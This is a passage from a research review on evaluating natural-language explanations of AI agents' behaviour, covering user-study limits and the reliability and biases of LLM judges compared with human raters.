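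Subtracting each user's average makes sense for separate ratings of A and B, but on a preference scale it can erase the preference itself. A user who answers 5 in every scenario has a strong and consistent preference for B. Subtracting that user's average turns every answer into zero, which looks like indifference. In the divided survey, with several identical answers from each person, this would remove the disagreement.

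Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, used raters' written reasons instead. Eight crowdworkers judged whether answers to questions about news articles were complete, and explained each judgement. In one case, some pointed out the same omission but disagreed about whether it was minor or major. GPT-4 converted each rating and its reason into a score from 0 to 100, using rules such as deducting 5 to 30 points for missing minor details. This brought the scores closer to the ones experts gave when they applied the same rules to the same reasons.

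The method assumes that there is a correct rating, which is plausible when raters check an answer against an article. It is less plausible for explanations of an agent's actions, because two users may notice the same missing detail and only one may need it. Deducting a fixed number of points for that omission would then replace the users' priorities with those of whoever wrote the rules. Researchers could still use the written reasons to find out why users disagree, without forcing their judgements onto one scale.

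### Other users and repeated studies

Statistical adjustment cannot make a study of students represent robot operators. Schuff and colleagues argue that every evaluation of explanation quality applies only to a specific group of people. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between samples from the same group, but not for differences between the study's participants and the system's eventual users.

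Suppose some users rate detailed explanations one point higher than short ones, and the rest rate them one point lower. If 70% of students prefer detail but only 30% of operators do, detailed explanations will score on average 0.4 points higher than short ones among students and 0.4 points lower among operators. A researcher cannot reweight the student results to predict the operators' ratings from a published average alone. They would also need to know the proportions, and students and operators who prefer detail would have to respond in the same way.

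Online samples have similar limits. Truss and colleagues wanted to study non-experts and excluded people with doctorates when they recruited online, yet 59% of their participants said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly. In *Explanation Navigator*, which also recruited through the platform Prolific, 71% reported less than moderate familiarity with AI systems. Results from the two samples could differ because of this difference in experience alone. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies of explanations and attributed them mainly to differences in method. Differences between the users and scenarios could also have contributed.

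Repeating a study with new people helps, but the averages may not show everything that changed. Truss and colleagues had run an earlier version of their study with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o. Understanding rose by 0.43 points, close to the 0.35 in the main study. But the explanations also nearly doubled the median time on a page, from 21 to 41 seconds, while in the main study they added only about one second.

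The explanation of the circuit-board chart is nearly 200 words long, but in the main study the median time on that page was 15 seconds, including the time to answer the questions. Most participants can't have read it all, yet this scenario had the largest gain in understanding among the seven. Some people may have felt that they understood more just because there was an explanation. A third condition, with text of the same length and style but about a different chart, would show how much of the gain depended on the explanation's content.

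## Can a language model stand in for human raters?

A reliable study needs many users and scenarios, which take time and money to gather, so researchers often use a language model to rate explanations instead. Whether this *LLM judge* can replace people depends largely on what information it has about the agent and on how much people agree with each other.

### What the judge sees

An LLM judge's prompt contains the text to judge and a *rubric*, which defines the criteria and the possible scores. Some judges score one explanation at a time or answer yes-or-no questions about it. Others rank several explanations of the same action, which always puts one first, even if they are all wrong.

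The rest of the prompt matters more. Suppose the engineer in the search-and-rescue task is exploring, but the explanation given is that it moved east to clear rubble. A judge that sees only this text can assess whether it is clear and sounds reasonable. With the map, the judge can also check that the rubble exists. But it has good grounds to reject the explanation only if the prompt includes the engineer's policy or a log of its other moves. Otherwise the judge may well assume, as GPT-4 did when it explained these agents, that rescuers deal with rubble first. In the Crafter benchmark, language models gave almost perfect fluency scores to explanations that mostly failed the faithfulness tests.

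### Ranking explanations against a known intent

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, their judge, a correct explanation of each move as a reference. A program could write these references because the agents ran on handwritten rules. GPT-4o also received one criterion and three generated explanations in random order, and ranked the three from best to worst. One was generated from the decision path, one from sampled states and actions, and one from a prompt with no data on the agent's behaviour.

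Besides search and rescue, the researchers used *Pacman* and BabyAI, where an agent has to reach a red ball among other objects. Each setting had 100 samples. The table shows the percentage of times GPT-4o ranked each kind of explanation first when GPT-4 had written all three.

| Setting and criterion | Decision path | Sampled states and actions | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble-first agents, correctness | 50 | 29 | 21 |
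| Rubble-first agents, informativeness | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| Explore-first agents, strategy | 52 | 35 | 13 |
| BabyAI, goal | 47 | 27 | 26 |
| Pacman, correctness | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| Pacman, informativeness | 49 | 29 | 22 |

The decision path usually came first, even when older or smaller models wrote the explanations. The exception in the table is correctness in *Pacman*. The gap there, between 40 and 32, could be chance, or the explanations written without behaviour data may have contained fewer errors because they were more cautious. Those explanations came last on informativeness.

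These percentages show how often GPT-4o preferred each type of explanation, not how often the explanations were correct. For exploring agents, GPT-4o ranked the sample-based explanation first on strategy in 35 of 100 cases, although an expert had found that sample-based explanations identified the strategy far less often than those generated from the decision path. In some of the 35 cases, both explanations were probably right and GPT-4o had to choose between them on other grounds.

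The studies with people include only one of the judge's comparisons, between the decision path and samples. GPT-4o favoured the decision path, as did the 2023 participants. The 2025 participants did not, but they predicted the agent better with it, so the judge's ranking was closer to what helped them than to what they said they preferred.

The disagreement between GPT-4o and the participants may be smaller than it looks. On informativeness for rubble-first agents, GPT-4o's first places split 42 to 28, or 60–40, a difference the small 2025 study could well have missed. Their tasks also differed, since GPT-4o compared each explanation with the agent's true intent, while participants watched the agent move and said which explanation helped them more.

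### Explaining a lunar lander

A benchmark from the University of Luxembourg compared LLM judges directly with human experts. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, had language models explain agents' actions in Lunar Lander and in Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The models received the state, the action and an estimate of how much each part of the state had contributed to it. The researchers tested three methods:

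- *Step-by-step prompting*: the model reasons about the action and writes one explanation.
- *Search*: the model repeatedly criticises, rewrites and scores its explanation, then keeps the best version.
- *Fine-tuning*: the model first trains on example explanations, which another model wrote and the researchers checked.

Human experts, not LLM judges, gave the main scores. They rated each explanation from 0 to 2 on *soundness* (whether it correctly describes what the action does and how this serves the agent's goal) and *fidelity* (whether it names the parts of the state that contributed most). The table shows average soundness in Lunar Lander.

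| Model | Step-by-step prompting | Search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | Not tested |

Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most. Search worked well only when the model that did the scoring was a good judge. Using DeepSeek R1 instead of Llama 3.1 70B for the scoring step raised soundness from 1.22 to 1.90, but using it only for the criticism barely changed soundness (1.27). The experiment used only 15 states per environment. The o1-preview model already had perfect scores, so the benchmark has little room to separate newer models.

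The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to score 198 of the Lunar Lander explanations, and took the majority verdict. It matched the experts' soundness score 76.3% of the time. But the experts had given 148 of the explanations the top score, so a judge that always answered 2 would have matched them 74.7% of the time. A weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. (The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which doesn't match its results table.)

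The judges agreed with the experts on only one of the 12 explanations that the experts had considered partly sound. They tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that got some things right and left others vague, such as one that said an action "stabilizes rotation" without saying how. The voting rule may have made this worse, because it recorded a 2 when the three judges gave 0, 1 and 2.

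Judges also treated harmless differences in wording as errors. They decided, for instance, that "assists rightward movement" contradicted "increases rightward movement".

The judges caught 66% of the 38 unsound explanations. The researchers then created 57 more by planting errors in sound explanations, and the rate rose to 80% (76 of 95). Belouadah and colleagues link the improvement to a more balanced set of examples, but the share of unsound explanations caught shouldn't depend on how many sound ones are in the set. The planted errors were probably just easier to spot. If the verdicts on the original 38 did not change, the judges caught 51 of the new ones, or 89%.

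The judges did better at ranking the explaining models by average soundness, where their rank correlation with the experts was 0.82. Their averages were off by 0.21 points on the two-point scale, which is accurate enough to detect that fine-tuning helped Llama 3.1 8B but not to choose between search and fine-tuning for GPT-4o.

### Why yes-or-no questions get more agreement

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) evaluated explanations of why a model expected a student to pass or fail an online course. It used yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text used the model's prediction correctly, instead of an overall rating. On a set of fewer than 50 explanations, GPT-4o gave the same answers as human experts 94.68% of the time. Most answers were "yes", so the two would often agree by chance. If each said "yes" about 92% of the time, as in the full results, this agreement corresponds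 to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.64. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.71.

Agreement was only 82.22% for one of the eight types of explanation, a basic contrastive one, because GPT-4o rated it much more harshly than the experts did. Swamy and colleagues still used GPT-4o to annotate the full set of explanations. In that set, the basic contrastive type met the requirement to use only the supplied analysis 45% to 65% of the time, while every other type met it more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o's strictness may explain part of that gap.

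Narrow questions leave less to interpret, for a judge as for a person. Two raters can agree that an explanation names the engineer's target and that it is six sentences long, but disagree about whether it is good. (Raw agreement is also higher with two possible answers than with five, simply because more answers match by chance.)

Other studies fit this pattern. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 explanations of forecasts and matched the human majority on 55 or 56 of them. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that judges agreed well with 12 people on whether explanations of software failures covered causes and remedies, but less well on brevity. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), kappa between judges and people was 0.86 for accuracy but 0.48 for the soundness of a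 plan to validate the explanation. People also agreed less with each other on the plan's soundness.

A narrow question doesn't help if the judge lacks the expertise to answer it. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from court documents were sufficient to explain a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4), and that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 30 documents.

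### How human disagreement limits the comparison

If people disagree about which answer is better, no language model judge can match them all, however capable it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96% of the labels for which answer was correct, while Llama 3.3 70B matched only 66%. On labels for which answer people preferred, leaving out ties, the two models scored almost the same, at 85% and 84%.

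A judge's agreement with people therefore needs to be compared with how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), people rating the accuracy of answers had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other, and the judges that the paper classes as human-like reached 0.78 to 0.82.

This comparison is easy to get wrong. Researchers often measure a judge against the average of several people, then compare the result with the agreement between two individuals. Suppose each person's rating is the explanation's true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally. The correlation between two people's ratings is then 0.50. A judge with errors of the same size has a correlation with the average of six people of

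1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/6)) ≈ 0.65

because averaging cancels much of their error. The judge looks better than a person although it is exactly as good. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) acknowledges that its judges surpassed the agreement between two experts for this reason.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by also measuring each person's agreement with the rest of the panel. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 notes on software changes explained the reason for the change. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for all the notes and for the half on which people disagreed most.

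| Comparison | All notes | Most disputed half |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the panel | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One person with the rest of the panel | 0.78 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 seems to beat people in the first two rows, but not when a person has the same advantage of being compared with a panel. Its remaining lead on the disputed notes was not statistically significant. Selecting disputed items can also create a false lead. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person also seemed to outperform the other raters.

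Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on all the notes when given the same prompt as GPT-4, so a more capable model does not necessarily match human raters more closely.

### Order, length and a model's own text

Some judges favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Norman and colleagues measured this bias by showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, while Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, so a judge's consistency may just reflect its bias. Zhang and colleagues randomised the order, which stops the bias from favouring one method on average. Judging every pair in both orders does this too, and shows which verdicts depend on the order.

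The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which covers judges that handle images as well as text, provides the most direct of the three tests because it compared answers with wordier versions that meant the same thing. Some judges strongly favoured the wordier versions.

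*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models', which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes as particularly concerning. *MM-JudgeBias* found signs of it, but *Judging the Judges* found preferences that did not consistently match the judge's own model family. In Belouadah and colleagues' study, judges rarely misread the wording of explanations from their own family, so part of the bias may come from judges sometimes scoring a familiar style higher because they understand it better.

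Self-preference can't explain Zhang and colleagues' rankings, because the same model wrote all three explanations each time. This bias is a bigger risk when a study compares explanations from several models and uses one of them as the judge.

### Can one verdict represent different users?

Even an unbiased model judge may give one verdict where users would disagree. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, the model judges were almost unanimous on causes and remedies, while the human raters were unanimous less often, and never on brevity. If half of an agent's users want short explanations and half want detailed ones, a judge that always picks the short one will match only half of them, however many times it is run.

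Adding more judges does not necessarily help. The majority vote in the Luxembourg benchmark removed disagreement between the three models. He and colleagues also tested two panels built from a single small model. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and negotiate a score. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of different judging strategies. On the readability of code, the panels scored 0.52 and 0.46, compared with at most 0.19 for the three newer models alone. On the notes about software changes, they scored 0.37 and −0.04. Both panels aim for a single score, so neither simulates a group of users with different needs.

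Disagreement between models is not a substitute for disagreement between users either. In the study of court documents, models often disagreed about the same document while the legal expert's judgements were stable, so the models' disagreement may have been mostly noise.

Chen and colleagues came closer to simulating individuals by training small models to imitate particular people, but each model learned from one person's earlier answers about pairs of sentences. A prompt that asks a model to respond as an engineer or a beginner provides no such evidence about real users, and the model may produce a stereotype.

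Winikoff's survey suggests a way to test simulated users of an agent. Simulated users should tend to prefer what people prefer in the scenarios with a clear preference, and divide into similar groups in the scenario where people split. Matching the overall average would not be enough. Because this test needs answers from real users, simulated users could at best extend a user study to new scenarios, and researchers would still have to check some of those with people.
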